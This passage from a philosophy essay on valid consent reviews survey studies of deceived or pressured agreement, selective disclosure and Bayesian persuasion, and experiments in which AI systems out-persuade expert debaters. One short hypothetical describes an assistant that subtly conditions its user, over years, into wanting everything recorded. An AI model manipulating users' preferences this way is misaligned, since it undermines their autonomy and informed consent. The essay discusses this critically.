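Partial validity also explains why the visitor and the surgeon should act differently. The visitor has almost no reason to take the ornament, so even a weakened duty means he should leave it. The surgeon has a strong reason to operate if the operation is the patient's best chance of recovery. Refusing on the grounds that the patient's society has treated her badly would also deny her a treatment she wants. Enoch similarly says that when people choose the best option injustice has left them, taking that option away without changing anything else adds insult to injury.

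The surgeon has options besides operating or refusing. If the patient's society has deprived her of other ways of thinking about illness and work, the surgeon can introduce her to people who live well with the condition and give her time to reconsider. If she still wants the operation, the preference is closer to being her own. Like debiasing, this improves her consent without overruling her.

The visitor and the surgeon did nothing to shape the preferences they encountered, and a consent-receiver who has shaped someone's preferences has a weaker claim to rely on them. Suppose Peter's assistant has spent three years being a little warmer whenever he shared something private and a little cooler when he kept to himself, until he likes the idea of having everything recorded. The provider can't treat his enthusiasm as something it merely found, and *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise holds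 that responsibility extends to the design of the interactions through which people form their preferences. It would be different if the provider had let him try the recordings for a month and he had found he liked being able to check what his doctor had told him, because he would then have come to want them much as Holt came to want a second child.

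## How ordinary people judge consent obtained by pressure or lies

Philosophers usually test their accounts of consent against judgments about cases that they expect readers to share, but people without philosophical training often judge such cases differently. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), the legal scholar Roseanna Sommers found that most of the Americans she surveyed thought someone could consent to sex, surgery or a sale even if the other party had lied to get their agreement.

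### Consent despite a lie

In each of Sommers's scenarios, one person lies about something he knows is a deal-breaker for the other. In one, Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Sommers asked 100 people to rate how far Ellen had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). The average rating was 77. About a third gave the maximum, and only 12% gave a rating below 50. Yet they thought Frank had behaved badly, rating the wrongness of his behaviour at 85 out of 100 on average.

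The results were similar when the consent was to something other than sex. In one case, Marvin would refuse ankle surgery if he had to pay for it, so his doctor lies and says his insurance will cover it. The average rating for Marvin's consent was 67. It was 73 for a couple who bought a house after the seller lied about termites, and 82 for a man who let the police search his flat after they lied about what they were looking for. The average was lower, at 49, when a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner, though 60% still said he had not raped her.

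Sommers also tested whether people thought it made any moral difference that a deceived person had said yes. Sophia is about to have ankle surgery, and her surgeon offers to fix a bunion on her other foot during the same operation. She wants this only if her insurance covers it. In one version, the surgeon tells her that it doesn't, she refuses, and he fixes the bunion anyway. In the other, he falsely tells her that it does, and she agrees. Among 101 people who each read one version, the average rating for consent was 42 after the lie and 8 after the refusal. Those who read about the lie were also less inclined to punish the surgeon for operating against Sophia's wishes (5.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.2).

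Sommers concludes that people treat deceived agreement as real consent, but these results support a weaker conclusion. The rating of 42 is below the midpoint, while 5.0 still indicates fairly strong support for punishment. When Sommers asked participants to vote as jurors, 60% said the surgeon had committed battery even though Sophia had agreed, not significantly fewer than the 69% who said so when she had refused. Participants may have thought her consent was only partly valid, or they may have disagreed with each other, since individual ratings varied widely.

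### Lies compared with threats

Sommers compared lies with threats in two stories about Ann and Kevin. In one, Ann won't sleep with married men, and Kevin falsely tells her he isn't married. In the other, Kevin threatens to spread an embarrassing secret of Ann's unless she sleeps with him. Ann sleeps with him in both. Sommers chose this lie and this threat because a separate group had rated them about equally wrong.

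A group of 111 people rated Ann's consent at an average of 76 after the lie and 31 after the threat. Another 151 people rated the same two stories, or a third in which Kevin buys Ann drinks until she can hardly stand. On a seven-point scale, they rated the sex as more consensual after the lie (5.5) than after the drinks (3.9) or the threat (3.2).

In written comments, participants often said that Ann had made her own choice when she was deceived but had no choice when she was threatened. One wrote that Kevin had "manipulated her" by lying, but thought she had consented because he did not physically force her.

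Bromwich and Millum would disagree, because they count both lies and threats as illegitimate control. The participants have noticed a real difference, since Ann could have turned Kevin down without penalty when he lied. But that freedom was of little use to her, because the lie hid her reason to do so.

This experiment compares only one threat with one lie, and people judge some lies much more severely. It therefore does not show that people always think threats undermine consent more than lies do.

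### Which lies people think matter

In the scenario for another experiment, Alexandra spends the night with Mike. While he is out getting coffee, his identical twin Barry gets into bed with her, pretending to be Mike, and she agrees to have sex. Participants rated her consent at 26 on average, compared with 46 when a man lied to her about having HIV and 79 when he lied about being married.

Manson could explain this by saying that people usually object more strongly to sleeping with the wrong person than to sleeping with a married one. Sommers tested this explanation against the alternative that a lie about identity changes what the act is. She gave 604 people scenarios in which a lie about the act itself mattered less to the victim than a lie about something else.

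In one scenario, Brett volunteers to let a professor examine him in front of medical students because he wants to do something useful. In the first version, the professor says he will examine Brett's abdomen but examines his ears instead. In the second, he says the students will learn something new, although they have already covered the material. Participants thought Brett cared more about the students' learning than about which part of his body the professor examined, yet they saw more consent when the professor lied about the learning. Sommers found the same pattern in scenarios about a purchase and a tattoo.

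She infers that people judge consent by whether a lie concerns the essence of the act, not by how much it matters to the person deceived. This is close to the nature-of-the-act test that Green defends. But Brett never agreed to an ear examination, so most philosophers would say he did not consent to it, however little he minded. They would disagree with the participants only about the lie about the students.

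The essence of an act is also hard to define without relying on judgments about consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, looked for an independent measure in how people describe actions. Of the two linguistic tests she considered, the "by" test predicted judgments about consent, but the "basically doing" test did not.

### Being able to choose well and doing so

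In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) asked whether people think valid consent requires an autonomous decision or only the ability to make one. They call a decision autonomous if a person makes it rationally and in line with her own values.

The first experiment used scenarios about surgery, sex and a police search. In one version of the surgery scenario, Marvin thinks carefully about the operation and agrees. In another, he is just as capable of careful thought but agrees without any, and in a third, he is incapable of weighing pros and cons. In the second experiment, the patient was subject to an influence such as an impulse, a superstition or peer pressure.

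In the third, Sam wants to sell a diamond bracelet that belongs to Jessica, who is in hospital. He cares only about the money and suspects she will regret the sale, but she agrees to it. Melanie, who knows none of this, then buys the bracelet online.

The table gives average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the person's consent was valid. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers excluded people who failed comprehension checks. The figures in brackets include everyone.

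| Experiment | Used the ability | Had the ability but didn't use it | Lacked the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, sex or police search (364 people after exclusions) | 6.0 (5.9) | 6.4 (5.9) | 4.8 (4.7) |
| Surgery, with a particular influence (384) | 6.2 (5.7) | 5.9 (5.2) | 5.2 (4.7) |
| Jessica's bracelet (153) | 5.8 (4.6) | 4.8 (4.3) | 2.8 (3.0) |

People consistently judged consent to be less valid when the person giving it lacked the ability to decide autonomously. The evidence that they don't care whether the person uses this ability is weaker. In the second experiment, failing to use it made a significant difference before some participants were excluded, but not after. The exclusions removed more than half of the participants who read about a capable patient deciding badly, but only about a quarter of those who read about one deciding well, so the remaining groups may not be comparable.

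In the bracelet experiment, failing to use the ability still affected participants' judgments after the exclusions. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that some participants didn't believe Jessica could think clearly in hospital, even though the story said she could.

After the exclusions, 81% said the bracelet now belonged to Melanie if Jessica had thought carefully, 57% if she could have but didn't, and 21% if she was unable to. But most people thought Sam was wrong to sell it if Jessica had agreed without thinking. Like DeGrazia and Millum, they seem to have accepted that it can be wrong to rely on valid consent.

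Demaree-Cotton and Sommers suggest that this may explain the earlier findings about lies, since a deceived person can still reason as well as before. But Ann can too when Kevin threatens to reveal her secret. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers expect people to require freedom from outside interference as well, which would explain the judgment about the threat. That would leave unclear why people don't count a lie as interference too.

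The peer-pressure scenario comes closest to manipulation, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other scenarios in the second experiment. However, it tests how people judge a patient who gives in, not someone who deliberately exploits a weakness. Participants might have been less willing to accept the patient's consent if they had read that a brother had spent weeks making him feel like a murderer, as Tom did to Daniel.

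A commentary on the legal website Jotwell applies these findings to contracts that people sign without reading. Someone who clicks "agree" without looking resembles the version of Marvin who could have thought about surgery but didn't. The comparison is imperfect because, as the commentary points out, nobody could read all the contracts companies give them.

### Related studies

In some settings, people do care how informed a person was when they consented. In *Public attitudes towards consent for the donation of surplus frozen eggs*, participants judged a woman's consent to give her eggs to research. They rated their agreement that her consent was valid on a seven-point scale. The average was 6.5 if she had received specific information, 5.8 if she had received only broad information, and 4.9 if she had received none. All three averages are above the midpoint, but the drop shows that people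 think valid consent depends on more than a competent person saying "yes".

In *Does It Matter What People Lie About?* (2025), Jung, Krebs and Leszczyńska asked 832 German students and 885 people in Germany, Italy and the United States about lies in contract negotiations. Participants were generally more willing to call a lie immoral than to say it should let the deceived party cancel the contract. This resembles Sommers's finding that people condemn liars but think their victims have consented. But someone might let a contract stand for reasons other than consent, such as a belief that negotiators should look after themselves.

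*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes an attempt to replicate Sommers's work on essential lies with 202 AI-simulated personas. They judged a case in which a clerk lied to a customer about either what the customer was buying or whether it would earn reward points. A match with human participants' answers would not independently confirm Sommers's results, because the models may have learned from texts that discuss them. The experiment tests AI as a substitute for survey participants, not how people judge consent obtained by an AI.

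### Whether participants meant valid consent

Perhaps the people who said that Ellen consented meant only that she said yes. If so, they were reporting token consent and did not disagree with philosophers.

The comparison with threats is strong evidence that participants were not reporting only whether Ann agreed. She agrees to sleep with Kevin in both stories, so their ratings should otherwise have been similar. The bracelet experiment also counts against that explanation, because people who thought Jessica's consent was valid were more likely to say that Melanie could keep the bracelet.

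But the wording did affect some answers. The table shows how participants answered different questions about Ann, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | After the lie | After the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Did Ann consent? | 76 | 31 |
| Did she freely choose to have sex with Kevin? | 83 | 30 |
| Did she do so voluntarily? | 85 | 33 |
| Did she give him permission? | 82 | 57 |
| Did she let him? | 83 | 57 |

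After the threat, participants were much more willing to say that Ann gave Kevin permission than that she consented, but after the lie the wording made little difference. Participants probably didn't think that Ann had released a blackmailer from any duty, so at least some of them must have used "permission" to mean something closer to token consent.

This matters for the later experiments because Demaree-Cotton and Sommers measured valid consent with three statements, one of which was that the doctor "had Marvin's permission". It may help explain why the average rating was above the midpoint even for people who were completely incapable of weighing up pros and cons.

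The token-consent objection therefore explains some of the high ratings but not the difference between lies and threats. It would be better to ask people directly whether the liar wronged his victim by having sex with her or operating on her, as well as by lying. Sommers's questions about punishing Sophia's surgeon come close to this, and the answers gave less clear support for the view that lies leave consent valid.

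### What the judgments can show

A speaker at a University of Oxford seminar argued that the ordinary concept of valid consent is relevant to ethical theory. It is relevant when philosophers rely on the claim that everyone shares their verdicts. Sommers quotes a philosopher who writes that "everyone agrees" that fraud invalidates consent, but her surveys show that not everyone does. The surveys also make it harder to defend the deal-breaker view by appealing to intuitions about cases like Ellen's.

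But Sommers does not think surveys can settle which consent is valid, because most people can be wrong. She also criticises the view she attributes to most people, because it ignores what each person cares about. Dougherty rejects a fixed list of core features for much the same reason.

Some participants gave as a reason that the victim should have checked what the liar told her. Sommers doubts that blaming the victim explains why people judge lies and threats differently, since they could equally blame Ann for sharing an embarrassing secret. Such blame may still have raised some ratings, but it is a poor reason for thinking that consent is valid. Marvin could have phoned his insurer, but his failure to do so doesn't entitle his doctor to rely on the lie.

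People reading a short story may also underestimate the pressure they would feel in person. *Roseanna Sommers*, a Scholars Strategy Network profile of her work, describes laboratory experiments in which almost everyone handed over their phone to be searched when asked. Far fewer people in a separate sample thought such a search was reasonable. Telling participants about their rights beforehand had little effect.

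The philosophers' case that lies invalidate consent rests on more than intuitions about sex and surgery. Survey participants may not have considered Bromwich and Millum's argument about control, and those who said that the deceived Ann made up her own mind did not answer it. The participants' judgments are a good reason to doubt that the philosophers' conclusion is obvious, but a weak reason to think it is false.

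These judgments also affect how victims respond. One of Sommers's participants said a doctor had lied to him about whether his insurance would cover a procedure. The participant was angry and thought he might have grounds to sue, but he believed he had still consented of his own free will. So if someone doesn't complain after learning of a lie, that is poor evidence that their consent was valid.

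## Whether persuasion by true statements can undermine consent

Joan's surgeon might say only true things about the heart operation, choosing them for their likely effect on her. Unlike Sommers's participant, whose doctor had told him something false, Joan would have no false statement to point to if she complained afterwards.

Many philosophers would think this a good defence, provided that the surgeon gave Joan reasons and she acted on them. They treat rational persuasion as the respectful alternative to coercion and manipulation because it leaves people free to weigh the reasons and decide for themselves. In *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) goes further and treats offering people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising their rational agency. On the standard view, it is hard to see how true reasons could invalidate anyone's consent.

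### When true reasons wrong the listener

Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, argue that rational persuasion can be pro tanto wrong. They use a strict account of it, so that nobody can dismiss their examples as something else. On this account, A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude, such as a belief or an intention, if:

1. A brings it about that B adopts the attitude.
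2. A does so only by giving B reasons for adopting it.
3. B adopts it because she recognises at least some of those reasons.
4. A intends all of this.

A reason here is a fact that counts in favour of the attitude, and A must state it explicitly. A falsehood therefore can't be a reason. Threats and bribes don't qualify either, because they create a new incentive for B. The third condition rules out flukes, where A changes B's mind but not through the reasons A gave. Suppose you ring a friend to tell her that her old phone is insecure. She doesn't care about security, but she notices how bad the sound is and decides to buy a new phone. Mitchell and Douglas claim only that the four conditions are jointly sufficient, so there may be other kinds of rational persuasion.

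They then list five features that philosophers have used to explain why coercion, manipulation and similar kinds of influence are wrong. The influence may:

- interfere with the person's autonomy, by making it harder for her to decide for herself
- lead her into a mistake, such as a false belief or giving a reason too much weight
- treat her as less than a moral or rational equal
- harm her
- come from someone who lacks the standing to influence her in that way, as when a stranger takes sides in a married couple's argument.

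Mitchell and Douglas assume that each of these makes an influence pro tanto wrong, and look for cases of rational persuasion that have at least one of them.

In their simplest case, Charles wants to know whether the corner shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window lists these hours, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned that it was closed. All of this is true, and Charles concludes that the shop is open. Daphne has led him into a mistake and will waste his time if he walks there.

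We could object that Daphne doesn't persuade Charles *only* by giving him reasons, because she also relies on withholding the fact that would settle the matter. If so, she breaks the second condition, and the case is not rational persuasion. But nearly everyone who tries to persuade someone leaves something out, so a defender of the standard view would still have to say which omissions matter. However we classify the case, Joan's surgeon can't defend herself merely by showing that everything she said was true and relevant.

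Politicians often leave things out to suit their audience. In an example from Claudia Mills, a politician visits a conservative district hit hard by a recession, where he talks about jobs and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his plan to cut government funding for AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable because nobody can cover every policy at every event. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he chooses his topics by what will win votes rather than by what each audience cares about most. People expect him to raise whatever is most relevant to them, so his silence may mislead them.

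Online, a campaign can also keep the same message and search for the people most likely to respond to it. The evidence that this works is mixed. Mitchell and Douglas cite a study in which Facebook advertisements before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas had almost no effect on overall turnout, but advertisements about abortion raised turnout among women in competitive districts by 1.86 percentage points.

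Gorin describes a politician who hides nothing about her policies. She finds out what most voters want, gives them good arguments for it, promises to do it, and keeps her promises so that they will re-elect her. She doesn't care about any of it. The voters are right about what she will do and wrong only about her beliefs and values.

Whether a speaker's insincerity matters depends on how much the listener relies on her sincerity. A voter who has followed a politician's arguments and agrees with them loses little by learning that the politician doesn't care. Joan is in a weaker position if her surgeon gives her sound reasons for an operation but cares only about filling the operating list. The reasons are still sound, but Joan may be relying on the surgeon to tell her if there were equally good reasons against the operation.

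### Good arguments at the wrong time

Persuasion can be objectionable even when it is sincere and complete. *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (Tsai 2014) describes Claire, who is choosing between law school and graduate study in philosophy. Her father, Peter, bombards her with arguments for law school. The arguments may be good and Claire may be rational to accept them, but Tsai thinks the timing of Peter's intervention prevents her from working through the reasons for herself, which may make the decision less her own. On his view, giving someone reasons can be paternalistic when it is motivated by distrust of her ability to recognise or weigh them, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes on a decision that is hers to make.

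Mitchell and Douglas add that arguing with someone too late can be even more insulting than arguing too early. Suppose Bertha has an unplanned pregnancy and Alice, a mere acquaintance, has strong views on what she should do. Arguing with Bertha before she has had time to think implies that she might choose badly, but arguing after she has decided and made an appointment implies that she already has.

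Philosophers who accept this kind of criticism disagree about how to explain it. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that rational persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that such persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic. Roughly, this means that it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve her beliefs.

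The explanation based on the person's will is the easiest to apply to consent. If Joan asks her surgeon for advice, the surgeon doesn't intrude by giving it, even forcefully. If Joan asks for a week to think and the surgeon phones every evening with another argument, the surgeon is acting against Joan's will, however good the arguments are.

Power can make the intrusion worse. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes Craig, who has a chronic condition. His doctor explains at length why he should use a particular device, but can't say much about its cost or how it would fit into Craig's life. The doctor also decides which treatments Craig can have. McKenna thinks the doctor's pressure undermines Craig's autonomy, even if accepting the arguments would be rational.

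### Anna and Bob

Unlike Daphne, some people hold back evidence because they sincerely believe it would mislead. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her strong pro-choice position. She accepts the facts but thinks he would be mistaken to draw that conclusion from them, so she deliberately doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

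1. A aims to persuade B of a claim.
2. A holds the claim to be true and rationally justifiable.
3. A knows of something true that B might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. A deliberately doesn't mention it, because she is concerned that it could mislead B.
5. B has no compelling reason to expect A to leave it out.

A surgeon would meet these conditions if she were sure that Joan needed the operation and kept quiet about a discouraging study in case Joan gave it too much weight. But she would not be manipulating Joan if she had only ten minutes and spent them on the points she considered most important. Breakey also allows people to put their best evidence first and to leave out what they know the other person already knows. Limited time becomes a weaker excuse as the conversation gets longer. Mentioning the study only in the small print, so that Joan will miss it, is still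 suppression.

Breakey has three objections to rational manipulation, all based on autonomy. One is that Bob hasn't consented to this kind of conversation. He agreed to discuss abortion with someone who seemed frank, and he naturally wants to hear everything he would consider relevant.

Another problem concerns what Breakey calls epistemic autonomy, or Bob's standing as someone who can think for himself. Anna substitutes her judgment for his. She also leaves him with a fragile belief, since he may abandon it and stop trusting her when he comes across the facts she left out. She loses the chance to learn from him, too. People tend to overestimate how rational they are, so Anna may be the one who is wrong about what the facts show.

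The last objection concerns personal autonomy, or Bob's right to run his own life. Even if Anna reasons much better than he does, she isn't entitled to decide what he should believe, and any choice he bases on a belief she chose for him will be less his own.

Bob hasn't agreed to Anna's way of arguing with him, but he may still have agreed to what he later decides to do. Similarly, Joan could reasonably resent her surgeon for hiding the discouraging study and still have validly consented to the operation, if the study would have made no difference to her.

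Anna might reply that Bob is responsible for his own beliefs and could have looked up the facts. Breakey answers that Bob, like the victim of a lie, has no reason to think anything is missing. Anna might also say that it is important for Bob to have true beliefs. Breakey thinks this could justify her only in rare, urgent cases with very high stakes.

### Known advocates

Breakey's fifth condition makes an exception where the listener should expect the speaker to leave things out. For example, jurors know that the rules of evidence keep some facts from them, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Salespeople and politicians have to argue for one side as part of their job, though they still shouldn't lie. In a bitter quarrel, nobody expects help from an opponent. And someone who consults a scientist can't complain that the scientist didn't bring up conspiracy theories. In each case, the listener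 can allow for what is missing or look for it elsewhere.

Sometimes it isn't clear what to expect from someone who is trying to persuade you. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect her to be frank with you even though she wouldn't be with other customers. Breakey also discusses a doctor who tries to persuade a patient to accept a treatment that is in his medical interests. The patient can expect her to concentrate on scientific matters, but because she needs his informed consent, he may also expect her to tell him anything she thinks he would find relevant. Breakey thinks these conflicting expectations make rational manipulation possible.

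Joan's surgeon could remove the ambiguity by saying that she is arguing for surgery. If the surgeon would rather not say this because Joan would then ask for the arguments against surgery, she is taking advantage of Joan's mistake about what kind of conversation they are having.

### Disclosure tests

This reasoning about the surgeon is an example of a disclosure test, which an influence fails if it would stop working once the target knew how and why someone was using it. Breakey calls his version a "sunlight test". Rational manipulation fails the test because Anna can't do it effectively with Bob's understanding and consent. If she told him she was leaving out facts he would think important, he would ask what they were.

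*Manipulation in politics and public policy* (Dowding and Oprea, 2024) uses a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is. We imagine the influencer honestly explaining what she is doing and why. Then we ask how embarrassed she would be to say it, and whether the target would feel manipulated on hearing it. The test is meant mainly for influences that don't openly give people reasons, such as the layout of a shop. A cafeteria could easily admit that it puts healthy food at eye level to encourage people to eat it. A supermarket might be less happy to admit that it sells its eye-level shelves to the highest bidder because customers tend to buy what is in front of them.

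Dowding and Oprea say that someone who gives reasons avoids manipulation if she meets two conditions. She must consider the reasons suitable herself, and she must intend to give relevant and truthful information without hiding anything that bears on her intentions. Anna hides facts because of what Bob would do with them, so she seems to break the second condition.

Embarrassment is an unreliable measure because some people are shameless. The target's reaction is a better guide, but it may depend on whether she likes the result. Disclosure tests also can't settle whether consent is valid. A robber's threat still works when the victim knows what he is doing and why, and so does Mike's guilt trip. By contrast, Jones's bluff about the lowest price he would take for the car lease works only if Smith believes it, yet their agreement seems valid.

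The tests are more useful for deciding what to ask next. If an influence would stop working once the target knew about it, we should ask what she doesn't know and whether the other party owed her that information.

### Eight findings out of twenty

Selective disclosure means saying only true things while holding back true things that point the other way. A simple calculation shows how powerful it can be. Suppose Joan's surgeon knows of 20 true findings, eight favourable and 12 unfavourable, about whether the operation is worthwhile for patients like Joan. Each favourable finding multiplies the odds that the operation is worthwhile by 1.5, and each unfavourable one divides them by 1.5. The findings are independent, and Joan starts with even odds (a probability of 50%).

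If the surgeon tells her all 20 findings, the odds become

1.5⁸ ÷ 1.5¹² = 1 ÷ 1.5⁴ ≈ 0.20,

which is a probability of 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 16%. If the surgeon tells her only the eight favourable findings and Joan takes them at face value, the odds become

1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6,

which is a probability of 25.6 ÷ 26.6, or about 96%.

Joan understands each finding correctly and gives it the right weight, but she wrongly assumes that the surgeon would have passed on any unfavourable ones she knew of. Eight favourable findings with no unfavourable ones would be excellent evidence from a surgeon who reported everything she knew, but they are much weaker evidence from one who leaves out everything unfavourable.

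If Joan knows that there are 20 findings and that the surgeon mentions all the favourable ones and no others, she can work out that the remaining 12 are unfavourable. Her estimate then returns to 16%, although she hasn't heard any of those 12.

Even a slight suspicion of selection makes a big difference. Suppose Joan thinks there is a 90% chance that these eight findings are all there are, and a 10% chance that the surgeon picked out the eight favourable ones from 20. Given the odds above, each finding has a 60% chance of being favourable if the operation is worthwhile and a 40% chance if it isn't. Joan should then be only about 50% confident, which is where she started, because eight favourable findings out of eight would be very unlikely even for a worthwhile operation, whereas eight out of 20 is quite likely for one that isn't worthwhile.

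Selective disclosure therefore works best on people who trust the speaker completely, as many patients trust their surgeons. Some evidence suggests that even people with reason to be suspicious don't protect themselves fully. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019) reports an experiment in which one participant, the researcher, could use private information to select a sample and win another participant's approval. In theory, this ability should sometimes hurt the researcher, but in the experiment it always helped, and the evaluators departed significantly from the theory's predictions. This could happen if they made too little allowance for the selection, though other mistakes could have the same effect.

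### The prosecutor and the judge

A perfectly rational listener who knows exactly how the other person selects the evidence can still be influenced. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and convicts only if the defendant is at least 50% likely to be guilty. Before any investigation, the probability of guilt is 30%. The prosecutor decides how to investigate but must report the result truthfully, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

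Of 100 such defendants, 30 are guilty. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. Each incriminated defendant is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Completely accurate | 30 | 0 | 100 |
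| Best for the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty, and he makes no mistake in doing so. If he is rational, his estimates of the probability of guilt must average 30% across all the defendants, and they do, because he puts 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero. But the prosecutor can still choose how the estimates are spread around that average. A completely accurate investigation would make the judge certain that 30 defendants are guilty, when 50% would have been enough to convict them. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an investigation that leaves the judge less certain about those 30 and raises his estimate for 30 innocent defendants to 50%.

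The investigation doesn't help the judge at all, since he would also have reached 70 correct verdicts by acquitting everyone.

A surgeon could influence Joan in the same way by choosing which scan to order. Suppose Joan thinks there is a 30% chance that she needs the operation, and would agree to it if she thought the chance was at least 50%. The surgeon orders a scan that is positive for everyone who needs the operation and for three in seven of those who don't. She tells Joan exactly how often the scan is wrong. If Joan is rational, there is a 60% chance that she will agree.

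The judge's knowledge of the investigation limits what the prosecutor can do. If she incriminated even one more innocent person, the probability of guilt would fall just below 50% and the judge would acquit everyone. That limit disappears if the judge doesn't know how she selects the evidence. If she secretly changes the investigation so that it incriminates everybody, while he thinks it still works as before, he will convict all 100 defendants, 70 of them innocent, even though she reports every result truthfully. Joan is similarly vulnerable if she assumes that the scan is never wrong, because a positive result will make her certain when she should be only 50% confident.

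The surgeon with 20 findings hides evidence she already has, whereas the prosecutor decides in advance what evidence there will be. A rule requiring people to disclose everything they know would therefore stop the surgeon but not the prosecutor.

### When the consent is invalid

Breakey, and Mitchell and Douglas, mainly ask whether persuasion is wrong, and most of their cases are about what people believe rather than what they consent to. McKenna warns that it may be wrong to press an argument on someone even if it is rational for them to accept it. Likewise, a person's consent may be valid even if it was wrong to press the argument on them.

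The surgeon who phones Joan every evening wrongs her by refusing to leave her alone. But if Joan knows the risks, is free to refuse and signs because the arguments convince her, the surgeon doesn't wrong her again by operating. If Joan signed only to stop the calls, however, the surgeon would have attached a penalty to refusal, and Joan's consent might well be invalid under Dougherty's Complaint Principle.

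Selective disclosure more often invalidates consent. If Joan agrees because she is 96% confident, and would have refused at 16%, Bromwich and Millum's account implies that her consent is as invalid as if the surgeon had lied. This is so whether the surgeon is like Daphne, who knows that her conclusion is false, or like Anna, who thinks hers is true. Anna's sincerity may make us blame her less, but it gives her no right to decide for someone else which risks are worth worrying about.

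A car seller can do the same thing without invalidating the sale, because buyers expect her to keep quiet about the car's ordinary drawbacks.

If a surgeon announced that she would give only the arguments in favour, Joan would expect her to leave things out, as she would expect of a seller, so this would no longer be rational manipulation in Breakey's sense. But the surgeon would still owe Joan the facts about the risks, and warning Joan that she is going to withhold them doesn't release her from that duty. Someone who isn't a manipulator under Breakey's exception for known advocates may therefore still fail to obtain valid consent.

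Joan's consent after the scan is harder to assess, because she has no false beliefs about the scan itself. If a more accurate scan was available, most patients would want to know that before agreeing to a dangerous operation, so a surgeon who doesn't mention it is withholding information she owes Joan. If the surgeon does mention it and Joan goes ahead without it, the consent seems valid, even though the surgeon chose the first scan to get Joan's signature.

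Finally, the surgeon might tell Joan all 20 findings but choose their order and timing for their effect. This would make no difference to a perfectly rational listener, because multiplying the odds in any order gives the same result. Real people are less consistent. Mitchell and Douglas cite an experiment in which Sander van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change, and also that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition against that view. The two messages cancelled each other out, although the petition was much weaker evidence.

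If Joan has heard and understood all the findings, her consent is probably valid, for the same reason as when she hears only that "90% survive". That is no longer true if the surgeon saves the 12 unfavourable findings for the end of a long appointment, when she can see that Joan is too tired to take them in. Joan then hears the findings without learning what they mean for her, and the surgeon has done much the same as putting them in the small print.

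## How persuasive AI systems have proved to be

Joan's surgeon would need a lot of skill and effort to choose, order and time 20 findings for their effect on one patient. An AI system can write a detailed argument in seconds, and researchers have recently run several large experiments on how well such systems change people's minds. They mostly test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

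These experiments measure attitudes, choices and small donations, not whether consent was valid. But they show how easily an AI can change a person's answer, and whether it needs falsehoods to do so.

### Competing with champion debaters

In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported four experiments in which AI systems and people competed to persuade others (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). They registered their plans before collecting the data, and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants.

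In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a statement about UK policy. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders had strong incentives to do well. Some were ordinary online workers, and others had come top in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, chose the policy issues themselves and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers in every group except the ordinary online workers could win up to £1,000.

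The table shows how far each group shifted attitudes compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems shifted them. All figures are in points on the 100-point scale.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

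The AI systems shifted attitudes by about 13 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

The number of people who changed sides matters more for consent than the average shift, because a person usually either agrees or refuses. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

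In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI about 21p more.

A donation is closer to consent than an attitude is, because the donor gives up money she was entitled to keep. But the stakes were very low, and the experiment didn't test whether the AI had left out anything that would have changed a donor's mind. Results about attitudes may not carry over to decisions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments that measured both attitudes and political behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the effects on the two can be uncorrelated.

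### More information, faster

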